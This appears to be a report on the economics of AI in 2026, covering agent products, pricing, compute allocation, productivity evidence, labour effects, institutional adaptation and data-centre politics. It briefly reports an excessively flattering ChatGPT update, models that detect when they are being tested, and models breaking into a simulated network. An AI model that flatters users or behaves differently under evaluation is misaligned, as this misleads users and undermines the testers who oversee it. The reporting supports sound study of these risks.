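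Meta's agent, Muse, went on sale in the United States on 8 September 2026, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up by 21 October. Muse has a free tier, plans at $20 and $100 a month, and no advertising (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*). Meta gives every user a separate virtual computer, including those on the free tier. It can afford this for a while because it sold $63.1 billion of advertising in the third quarter, but its free cash flow was still negative.

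### How companies try to close the gap

By autumn 2026 investors had become less patient. On 29 October, Alphabet's shares fell by about 12%, their worst day on record, after the company reported that its cash flow had become more negative (Ma (2026), *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*). OpenAI's latest funding round had raised $11 billion of a targeted $30 billion, according to Forlini (2026), *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*. In December, OpenAI was still struggling to reach a reduced target of $20 billion and expected to use up $45 billion of cash over the year.

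Advertising lets a company earn money from people who won't pay. OpenAI introduced it in ChatGPT in February 2026, and The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* describes it as a way to help cover AI costs. Annualised advertising revenue reached $1 billion by the end of August. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says that advertising helps keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion weekly users. After the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, OpenAI's finance chief said the annualised rate was $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). That is at most $3 a year for each weekly user and a fifteenth of the cash OpenAI expects to use up, even though the rate was measured at the busiest shopping time of the year.

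Limits on use raise the price of each task without changing the advertised price. In August 2025 Anthropic put weekly limits on its coding tool after finding that one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. In April 2026 it began charging subscribers by the token for using outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, which their plans had previously covered (Tangermann (2026), *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*). In September 2026 OpenAI reduced the usage included in its $200 plan, kept the price the same, and introduced a $500 plan (Forlini (2026), *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*).

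Competition limits how much companies can charge. At the same event, OpenAI offered developers a model almost as capable as its best one at a fifth of the price, during a price war with Anthropic. When the coding tool Cursor raised its prices in 2026, some business customers switched to Anthropic's Claude Code and others to open-source tools that cut their bills by up to 97% (Constantin (2026), in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond*).

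Growth in use might not cover the AI industry's investment without higher prices or lower costs. According to Tangermann, the research firm Gartner calculated that token use would have to grow 50,000-fold to 100,000-fold by 2030 to cover that investment, assuming a 10% profit on each token. Epoch AI estimates that use has recently grown tenfold a year, which would amount to a 10,000-fold rise in four years if that continued.

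### Agents that charge for completed work

Companies can also make money from agents by charging for results. In September 2025, OpenAI let Americans buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT and charged the sellers a fee for each sale. Meta plans to do something similar with Muse (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Shopping is Muse's most common use, and the average purchase is more than $200.

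Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps, which bring in several hundred dollars a year from each American. If Meta charged sellers 2% of each sale (an invented figure), a user would have to spend $15,000 a year through Muse to generate $300, which is about six average purchases a month. Subscriptions would provide some of the revenue, and in October Meta released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, partly to sell more of them (Faridi, 2026, *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks*). Sunny K S, in *Meta's Muse AI*, links Zuckerberg's wish to earn money from Muse sooner to its running costs.

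OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, on 29 September 2026, but only for business customers and subscribers on its Pro plans, which cost at least $100 a month. Altman said the restriction was partly because Dots need a lot of computing power (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). On 2 December OpenAI extended them to the $20 Plus plan, and to Europe.

Lower running costs made the wider release possible. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had started sending easier tasks to smaller models, and that OpenAI says its new GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. Plus subscribers pay a fifth of the price of the cheapest Pro plan. If they used Dots as much as Pro subscribers had, and Sol replaced Astra for all their tasks, the cost per subscriber would fall by more than the price. OpenAI's need for money and Muse's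 popularity were further reasons to hurry, but nothing OpenAI has published shows that either one determined the release date.

### Serving customers or training the next model

A chip that is running an agent can't be used for training at the same time. A company that owns its chips can also rent them out, so it gives up rent when it uses them for either purpose. SpaceX leases data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Musk says customers are renewing such contracts at higher prices. He aims to split SpaceX's computing power equally between its own AI products and outside customers, though he thinks Grok Bot may eventually use most of it. Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, and still lists a shortage of computing power among its major risks.

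When investors cut funding, how much research an AI laboratory gives up depends on what customers pay. A hypothetical laboratory rents 100 units of computing power for $10 billion a year under a contract it cannot cancel. It uses 60 units for R&D and 40 to serve customers, who pay $150 million per unit, or $6 billion in total. Investors cover the remaining $4 billion, but then agree to provide only $1 billion.

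| | Before | After the squeeze | After, if the laboratory also has to cut prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money from investors | $4 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Revenue per unit | $150 million | $150 million | $125 million |
| Units serving customers | 40 | 60 | 72 |
| Revenue | $6 billion | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| Units for R and D | 60 | 40 | 28 |

To sell 20 more units, the laboratory has to find more customers quickly. It might release a product it had meant to keep testing, or offer an expensive feature on cheaper plans. People outside the laboratory would see AI spreading faster.

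The laboratory's research has lost a third of its computing power. If R&D compute then grows 2.7-fold a year, as it would have without the loss, the laboratory stays about five months behind its original path. If it also has to lower prices, it falls about nine months behind. This example assumes that the laboratory has unmet demand to serve.

Something like the first half of this example may have begun at OpenAI. In the two weeks before it launched Dots, it held back all major releases except two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna. But it wanted to announce the rest at one event, so the pause is poor evidence of a change in priorities. It also released a new top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the frontier has not visibly slowed yet.

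Work on efficiency can reduce the conflict, and Meta expects to make Muse ten times as efficient within a year.

### What a bust would do to adoption

After a bust, owners of idle chips would lower their rental prices to attract customers, which would make AI cheaper to run. A company that rejected a system costing $100,000 a year because it would save only $80,000 a year might buy it at $60,000.

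But the price users pay may fall much less than the cost. Take the assistant that costs $30 a month to run and sells for $20. If a glut of chips cuts the running cost by 40%, to $18, and investors now insist on a 20% markup, the price rises slightly, to $21.60, even though the assistant has become much cheaper to run. Free users could lose access unless advertising covers the cost of serving them.

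Customers would also have less to spend if the bust caused a recession. They might cancel trials that have not yet saved money, and they would worry about relying on a supplier that could go bankrupt. A hospital that has built its record-keeping around a start-up's software may have to pay to set it up again if the start-up closes. This risk would make large, established suppliers more attractive and could slow the spread of new products.

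Budget cuts and bankruptcies would probably come in the first year, while the benefits of cheap capacity would last longer. If investors lost confidence in AI but the rest of the economy stayed healthy, adoption might hardly pause. Computing power was still scarce in late 2026, so the market fall had not yet shown whether either effect would occur.

### Do recessions speed up automation?

Recessions can also give companies a reason to automate. Replacing an office's old system might save $1 million but disrupt work for a month. If the disruption costs $2 million in lost sales during a boom but only $500,000 in a slump, the company should wait for the slump. By then it may also have laid off some of the staff, and can avoid replacing them.

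Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn tested this idea in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018). They compared online job advertisements from 2007 with those from 2010 to 2015 across US cities that the Great Recession affected to different degrees. The share of advertisements with education or experience requirements rose by roughly five percentage points more in hard-hit cities than in less affected ones. Demand for computer skills also rose more in hard-hit cities. These differences lasted until at least the end of 2015, and employers that raised their requirements also tended to invest more in equipment. The effect was strongest in routine office jobs.

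Employers may have become choosier because they had more applicants. Alicia Modestino, Daniel Shoag and Joshua Ballance found that employers lowered their requirements as the job market recovered after 2010. The larger pool of applicants probably explains part of the early rise, but it explains less well the differences that lasted until 2015 or the extra investment. Advertisements also show whom employers wanted, which may differ from whom they hired.

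Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* that about nine tenths of the US jobs lost in routine occupations since the mid-1980s disappeared within a year of a recession. Routine jobs used to come back when the economy recovered, but they did not after the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2009. Jaimovich and Siu calculated that total employment would have recovered much faster if routine jobs had returned as before.

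Job losses can be concentrated in recessions even when automation is steady. Suppose automation removes 1% of routine jobs every year, while the rest of the economy adds 1% in each of eight good years and removes 4% in each of two bad years. Routine employment then stays level in the good years and falls by 5% in each bad one. Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan made the related objection that many middle-skill jobs are in construction and manufacturing, which always shrink in recessions.

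Evidence from other countries also weakens the case that recessions speed up automation. In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels examined 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. Outside the United States, industries with more routine work did not have slower job recoveries in recent decades, although those countries had access to the same technology. Recessions may therefore speed up automation only under certain conditions, such as where employers can easily dismiss people.

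The findings on routine office work are the most relevant to AI, because AI can do much of the same work. They are less relevant to programming, legal drafting and other work without fixed rules, which older software could not do. Adopting AI also takes less money upfront. A company that had to buy machines in 2009 needed a loan when banks were reluctant to lend, but a company adopting AI can rent it by the month and stop if it doesn't help.

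A recession's effect on AI adoption also depends on its cause. The Great Recession began in housing and banking, when computers were cheap and their makers were mostly in good financial health. A similar recession today would probably speed up the use of AI in offices. The effect of a recession that began with an AI bust would be harder to predict, because the bust would weaken the companies selling AI and make customers doubt the technology.

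### Has competition shortened testing before release?

The clearest evidence of shorter testing comes from OpenAI. In 2023 it said it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after finishing its training. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with eight people familiar with the work, that competition had led OpenAI to give staff and outside testers just days to assess its newest models. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

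METR said that it tested OpenAI's o3 that month in a relatively short time, using only simple tools to draw out the model's abilities. This supports the claim that testers had little time, but the evidence for why comes from the unnamed people. Some of the change in testing time may also be harmless, since a small update takes less time to test than a new kind of model.

Later that month OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and began withdrawing it three days later. By its own account, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but trials with users had gone well and OpenAI went ahead. The testers had enough time to notice a problem, but the company gave more weight to what users liked. It may have done so to keep customers, though OpenAI did not say this.

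A late safety document is weaker evidence. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, which describes the model and its test results, about three weeks later. Google could have finished the tests before the release and written them up afterwards.

Companies have also accepted delays and extra costs. In summer 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests, though a free, downloadable model would not have brought in subscriptions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also found that testing had become harder, partly because models more often detect when they are being tested. Testers may therefore need more time to reach the same confidence.

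The launch of Dots shows commercial pressure to meet a date, but it doesn't show that OpenAI shortened testing. A source at the company told Forlini that staff worked long hours to have more than 20 products ready for its annual developer event. Dots need permission for sensitive actions such as changing a password. A shortage of computing power then limited Dots to the more expensive plans for two months, which gave OpenAI time to fix problems before millions more people could use them. If chips had been plentiful and cheap, OpenAI would have had less reason to wait.

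The best-documented cases of hurried testing date from 2025, when investors were still eager to fund AI, so rivalry was apparently enough to shorten testing without a shortage of money. A laboratory running out of cash would have an even stronger reason to release early, but there is no documented case yet of one cutting its tests for that reason.

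## How fast firms, workers and institutions adapt

A company can start using a new AI model on the day of its release, but it may need years to reorganize its work enough to benefit much from it. Schools, scientific bodies and governments also take time to respond to how people use AI. These delays matter to investors because the chips that companies bought in 2026 will last only a few years, and customers have to find profitable uses for them within that time.

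### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

The economic historian Paul David described a similar delay in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. American power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. They supplied about half by the early 1920s, when factory productivity began to rise much faster.

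In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and left the shafts in place, which saved a little energy. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then use lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and repair one machine without stopping the rest.

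Reorganizing production around electric motors usually required a new factory, so an owner whose old one still worked had good reason to wait. Growing industries needed new factories anyway, so they switched sooner. Paul David estimated that electrification explained about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

A firm that adopts AI has to reorganise jobs, train people and learn when to trust the results. An insurer that wants to use AI to assess claims, for example, must first check a large sample of the AI's decisions and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

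Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that the work of adopting new technology distorts productivity statistics. Statisticians count a new machine as an investment but leave out most of the hours a firm spends on new procedures and training. Productivity therefore seems to fall at first and rise later, in a J-shaped curve.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of sales a year. In the first year of an AI project, 20 of them stop serving customers to redesign the firm's work. In the second year only 10 do this, and the other 90 are 10% more productive than at the start. By the third year everyone is serving customers again and is 30% more productive than at the start. The last column values each worker's year of redesign work at $100,000.

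| Year | Sales | Sales per worker | Sales plus redesign work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | $10.0 million | $100,000 | $10.0 million |
| First | $8.0 million | $80,000 | $10.0 million |
| Second | $9.9 million | $99,000 | $10.9 million |
| Third | $13.0 million | $130,000 | $13.0 million |

Measured productivity falls by 20% in the first year, although the workers are producing as much as before. In the third year, measured productivity overstates the gain. The firm has put $3 million of work into its new procedures. If they last five years and the firm wants a 10% annual return, they cost about $0.9 million a year, so only about $2.1 million of the $3 million rise in sales is a true productivity gain.

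Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that, with such hidden investment in computers and software counted, US productivity was 15.9% higher than the official level by the end of 2017.

If a slump came in the first year, this firm would have given up $2 million in sales without any benefit yet, and a manager looking only at sales per worker might cancel the project. But managers can also use the J-curve to excuse a bad investment, because a project that will never pay off starts with the same fall in sales per worker.

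### What happened in software

Programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work, so the best measurements of adaptation so far come from software development. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within 12 months, measured in merged pull requests (sets of code changes the company has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

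The company did not reach its target until the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the announcement had little effect. He and colleagues estimated the effect of AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using it, with developers at the company whose AI use had not changed as a control. By their preferred estimate, AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest came with continued use. Heavy users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though this may be partly because productive developers use AI more.

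The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Two other statistical methods gave estimates of only about 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically significant. These methods may understate a gain that grows with use.

Adopting AI helped newer software projects more than older ones, much as electric motors helped newer factories more. It raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern programming tools, which may explain part of the difference.

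Reviewing code became a bottleneck. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company responded by giving much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo more changes than before, which is reassuring, but this measure includes only errors that someone noticed.

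This company was also unusual in setting no limit on AI use, and its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. He and colleagues therefore treat the gains as an upper bound. A company short of money would probably cap such spending, and might also demand more output while giving staff less time to learn. He and colleagues cite earlier interviews suggesting that this combination undermines the gains managers want.

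*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of the extra code reaches users. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

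| Measure of output | Multiple of earlier level |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that σ is only 0.25 for code and human effort. As in the earlier formula for research, σ measures how easily one input replaces another. If the two inputs have equal weight, doubling code alone raises final output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

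Across four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps rose overall, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them. The data exclude software that companies build for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

AI companies often charge by the token, so their revenue grows with the amount of code that models write. But customers earn money from finished software. If the number of software releases keeps growing much more slowly than the amount of code, some customers will decide they are paying for too many tokens.

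### Will AI spread slowly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect such bottlenecks across the economy. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argued that AI would take decades to transform society, an argument they restated in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They divide the process into four stages: developers make a capable model, developers build useful products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change. The last stage can be very slow because it often requires many parties to agree. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

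Narayanan and Kapoor think better models cannot remove these obstacles, even if AI learns to improve itself, because the obstacles are outside the technology. Their forecast of slow change assumes that models may keep improving quickly, so they rejected the support they gained when GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025.

The main counterargument is that people have adopted AI unusually fast. Bengio and colleagues found that it had spread faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million weekly users by early 2026. ChatGPT alone now has more than a billion. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests written by AI rose from almost zero to about 90% in around a year.

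User numbers are a poor measure of how much people have changed their work, because anyone with a phone can try a chatbot. Factory owners, by contrast, had to buy motors to adopt electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hardly anyone used OpenAI's "thinking" models until GPT-5 began selecting them automatically. Adoption also varies between countries. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half of the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

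Revenue is a better measure of how much work AI does. AI companies' annualised revenue is about $100 billion, only 1.2% of the $8.5 trillion that US employers pay for work AI could help with, and much of that revenue comes from other countries. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow. But if revenue doubled every year, it would exceed 9% of those wages in three years, which would be hard to call slow.

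The central disagreement is whether AI can also do the work of adapting to AI. If a company needs people to check AI's code, better models create a backlog of unchecked code. When AI also does much of the checking, as in He and colleagues' study, the backlog shrinks. AI cannot persuade a legislature or renegotiate a labour contract in the same way. Software and other office work will therefore probably change within years, while hospitals, courts and government agencies may well take decades.

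### The missing white-collar jobs

Workers also have to adapt, and the least experienced may find this hardest. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that funds job training, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say employers are failing to hire people rather than laying them off.

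The estimate depends heavily on the trend. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs by this count, compared with a predicted 33.4 million. If trend growth after 2019 had been about 0.7 percentage points a year lower, there would be no gap.

The timing also suggests that AI was not the original cause. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) says that finance, information and business services began losing jobs in late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared. Companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates were rising. AI could still have prolonged the decline after the original causes faded.

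Evidence about young workers points more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level work was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the wider economy. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by field of study. It finds that employment fell by five percentage points among new graduates in the fields most exposed to AI, and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying industries.

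Comparing fields helps rule out causes that affect all graduates equally, but it does less to rule out a slump in technology hiring, which would hurt computer science graduates most even without AI. McKinsey cites economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who attribute much of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work, because it makes beginners harder to train. It also cites Yale's Budget Lab, which has found no clear effect of AI on the whole economy. AI has probably reduced hiring for some first jobs, but nobody yet knows how many of the 1.5 million missing jobs it explains.

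RAISE US started in June 2026 with more than $500 million for education and training, or about $330 for each missing job. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). A fall in AI companies' profits and share prices could therefore also reduce the money available to retrain workers.

### Three institutions under pressure

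*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to compare institutions' responses. Developers and governments can reduce harm by changing which AI systems exist or who can use them. The paper calls everything else that reduces harm "adaptation" and groups it by when it takes effect. In its example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to its files.

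- Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive. The company can hide its employees' contact details.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to recognise such emails.
- Remedy limits the damage after an attack succeeds. The company can keep some false documents among its files, so that a thief cannot rely on what was stolen.

Monthly submissions to arXiv, a preprint server where scientists post papers before journals review them, roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, published that October, arXiv said its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". It responded by limiting each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October, and described the limit as a stopgap.

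The limit did not reduce total submissions. Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* that the server received 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September and a record at the time. A per-person limit cannot stop growth that comes from more people submitting one or two papers each. It may still have spared moderators some papers from the most prolific submitters, and one month is too short to judge its effect.

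The two largest US school districts reacted to ChatGPT within weeks of its release. Los Angeles blocked it in December 2022 and New York City in January 2023, though New York reversed its decision that May. In September 2026 both districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York's new ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles suspended use by all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*

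It is too early to know whether the 2026 bans have helped students learn. Schools can block AI on their own computers, but they have little control over its use for homework. A Stanford University review of research on AI in education found in November 2026 that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently (Education Week, *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple*). A temporary ban is easier to justify if districts use the time to run better trials.

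Cyber defenders had much less time to adapt. In the spring of 2026, Japan's privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month of data breaches caused by unauthorised access. It received 830 in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the earlier rate, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. Many of these attacks probably involved AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September and described it publicly on 24 November. The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December.

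The British agency said that AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The authorities took two or three months to warn the public, but many organisations had put off the necessary precautions for years. There is no sign yet that the warnings have reduced the number of successful attacks.

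### Adaptation buffers

Institutions could prepare earlier if they knew what was coming. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous ability and its spread to almost everyone. The most advanced models become more expensive to train each year, but matching an ability that already exists soon becomes much cheaper. Toner argues that governments can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but cannot prevent it indefinitely without extremely invasive controls, so they should use the delay to prepare.

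The buffer shrinks as AI becomes cheaper. Suppose reproducing an ability costs $100 million today and criminals can spend $1 million. If each year algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient and a dollar buys 45% more computing power, the cost falls about fivefold a year. Criminals can then afford the ability in 2.8 years. They may get it much sooner if a developer releases an open-weight model that has it, because they then have to pay only to run the model.

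On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The attack was easier than a real one because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access. But if open-weight models stay about eight months behind the leading models, one with similar skill could appear in the summer of 2027, which would leave hospitals and power companies little time to replace old systems.

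Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases of models with dangerous abilities, and that researchers could do so by getting better at predicting those abilities. She doubts this would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived at once, or if a new technique suddenly made already released models more dangerous. She is also less confident that it would help against AI systems that escape human control, because society has no experience of adapting to that.

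### Would a downturn give institutions time to adapt?

A fall in investment would probably lengthen some buffers. By the earlier estimates, a year of slower growth after a 10% cut in spending would delay new abilities by about five months. In the example of the $100 million ability, halving the rate of algorithmic progress for a year would also give defenders about five more months.

A fall in investment would give much less relief from AI that people already have. Researchers can keep writing papers with existing models, students can keep using them for homework, and criminals can keep running the open-weight models they have downloaded. Vicky Redwood, whose forecast Ma describes, expects adoption to keep growing after investment falls in 2028, because companies will still have the data centres they built during the boom and will add some more.

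Extra time also helps only if institutions can afford to use it. Suppose a hospital needs 20 months to replace its vulnerable computers, and a new kind of attack will become cheap in 24 months, so the hospital will finish four months early. A downturn delays the attack by five months, to month 29, but also cuts the hospital's budget for the work. If the pace of the work is proportional to the budget, a 20% cut stretches it to 25 months, and the hospital still finishes four months early. A 40% cut stretches it to about 33 months, which is about four months too late.

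Public bodies could face budget cuts soon after a crash. Most US states have to balance their budgets, and they collect less tax on investment gains when share prices fall. Schools that depend on state money might then have to cut teacher training just as they were deciding how to use AI. Companies often cut training in a slump too, although reorganising work disrupts less output when business is slow.

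Politicians and managers might also pay less attention to AI after a crash. Many people took GPT-5's disappointing release as a sign that AI mattered less than they had thought, and a collapse in share prices could have a stronger effect. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests this would be a mistake, because if society has absorbed only a small part of what existing models can do, it has years of adaptation ahead even if the next model arrives late.

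A mild fall limited to AI investment would therefore probably help institutions a little. Redwood expects something like this. A deep recession would be more likely to hurt them, because the harm from budget cuts would outweigh the benefit of delaying the threats. Institutions with money already committed would be in the best position. A school district with a three-year training grant signed in 2026 could keep teaching its staff through 2028, while one that had to ask for money each year might have to stop.

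## How voters and regulators respond to boom and bust

Voters and regulators decide where companies may build data centres and, increasingly, which AI models they may release. An investment boom makes the AI industry richer and more important to the economy, which helps it resist regulation. But it also puts data centres in towns where residents do not want them.

### Who pays for the electricity?

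A new data centre can raise its neighbours' electricity bills or lower them. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its grid and sells one million megawatt-hours, so customers pay $100 per megawatt-hour towards the grid. A data centre then starts buying another 250,000 megawatt-hours a year. If serving it takes new equipment costing $10 million a year, the charge falls to $88. If the equipment costs $50 million a year, the charge rises to $120. If the utility buys the more expensive equipment but the data centre never opens, the charge for the other customers rises to $150.

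A bust could raise household bills unless the utility has made the data centre's owner promise a minimum payment. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) advises communities to ask who pays if a planned facility uses less electricity than expected.

Economists disagree about how much data centres have raised electricity prices so far. *Large-Load Electricity Customers and Spillovers on Household Prices* (Scalera, Bosetti and Pecci, 2026), a paper for the Centre for Economic Policy Research, gives one of the largest estimates. It estimates that ten additional data centres raised local electricity prices by 13%, and a single hyperscale centre by 4%. Prices rose more for households than for businesses. The paper used the fibre-optic cable each area had before the AI boom to predict where companies would build once national demand surged.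 Nonprofit utilities, surplus power and competition between electricity suppliers may reduce the effect.

Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, whose work Nordqvist describes, found a much smaller effect in a study of 385 data centres and the 42 utilities that serve them. Between 2020 and 2025, new data centres raised household prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, about 4% of the total rise, and industrial prices by $5.40, about 15%. A household using one megawatt-hour a month would therefore have paid about $42 a month more in 2025 than in 2020, with less than $2 of that due to data centres.

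The two results are hard to reconcile. Rana and colleagues' study covers about nine data centres per utility, close to the ten in the CEPR estimate, yet $1.70 is only about 1% of a typical household price of $170 per megawatt-hour. The studies also differ on whether households or businesses are affected more. If areas with plenty of fibre also had ageing grids, the CEPR method would attribute price rises with other causes to data centres. Rana and colleagues' sample is small. Netessine also worked part-time at Amazon as an "Amazon Scholar" until April 2026, though the researchers took no funding from the companies they discuss.

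Studies that include earlier years mostly find small effects or even savings. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), by the power-industry research institute EPRI, predicted where data centres would be from a 1947 plan for interstate highways, whose designers could not have known about today's electricity prices. It found that doubling data-centre capacity lowered household prices by 3.5%. Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report on another study, which found that data centres raised household prices by 2.1% between 2010 and 2024. Earlier data centres could probably use more of the grid's spare capacity, so these results may not hold for the much larger ones now under construction.

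The economic costs of data centres also vary by region. HEC Paris' *AI Data Centers Amplify Grid and Energy Price Risks* (2026) estimates that, without new power plants, planned data centres would cost the rest of the US economy less than 0.1% of GDP. But two thirds of the loss would fall on Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas, where wholesale electricity prices could rise by 20% to 40%.

*Rising Electricity Rates* cites Heatmap Pro polls in which the share of respondents who blamed data centres for higher electricity prices rose from 28% in summer 2025 to 53% a year later. Cheaper electricity would not resolve residents' other complaints. They object to noise and exhaust from diesel generators, and some see data centres as a symbol of AI that may take their jobs.

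Governments can also protect households without restricting construction. Britain announced that it would remove the 5% value added tax on household electricity from October 2026. Zhou and Zou, writing for the London School of Economics, argue that policymakers must now decide who pays for the grid, power plants and backup supply that data centres need.

### What voters decided in November 2026

In Janesville, Wisconsin, the developer Viridian Partners proposed an $8 billion campus on the site of a factory that General Motors ran until 2008. Opponents responded with a ballot initiative that would require voter approval for projects costing more than $450 million, according to Ballotpedia (2026).

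MultiState, which tracks state legislation, reports that communities across the country began using ballot measures after Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centres. Lawmakers in at least 11 states had introduced bills for temporary bans by May, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026). Ballotpedia found that voters had sided against data centres in all four local measures decided by 11 August.

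On 3 November, voters decided another 41 measures and went against data centres in 40. The details in this table come from *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), which does not describe every measure.

| Place | What voters decided |
| --- | --- |
| Ohio (21 measures) | Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana banned data centres. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned those using more than 25 megawatts. |
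| Illinois (7 measures) | Communities backed moratoriums or restrictions, or rejected advisory questions in favour of data centres. |
| California (one community) | Banned data centres |
| Florida (one community) | Prohibited new data centres |
| Nevada (one community) | Rejected a proposal to allow data centres in the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area |
| New Jersey (one community) | Opposed an advisory question supporting data centres |
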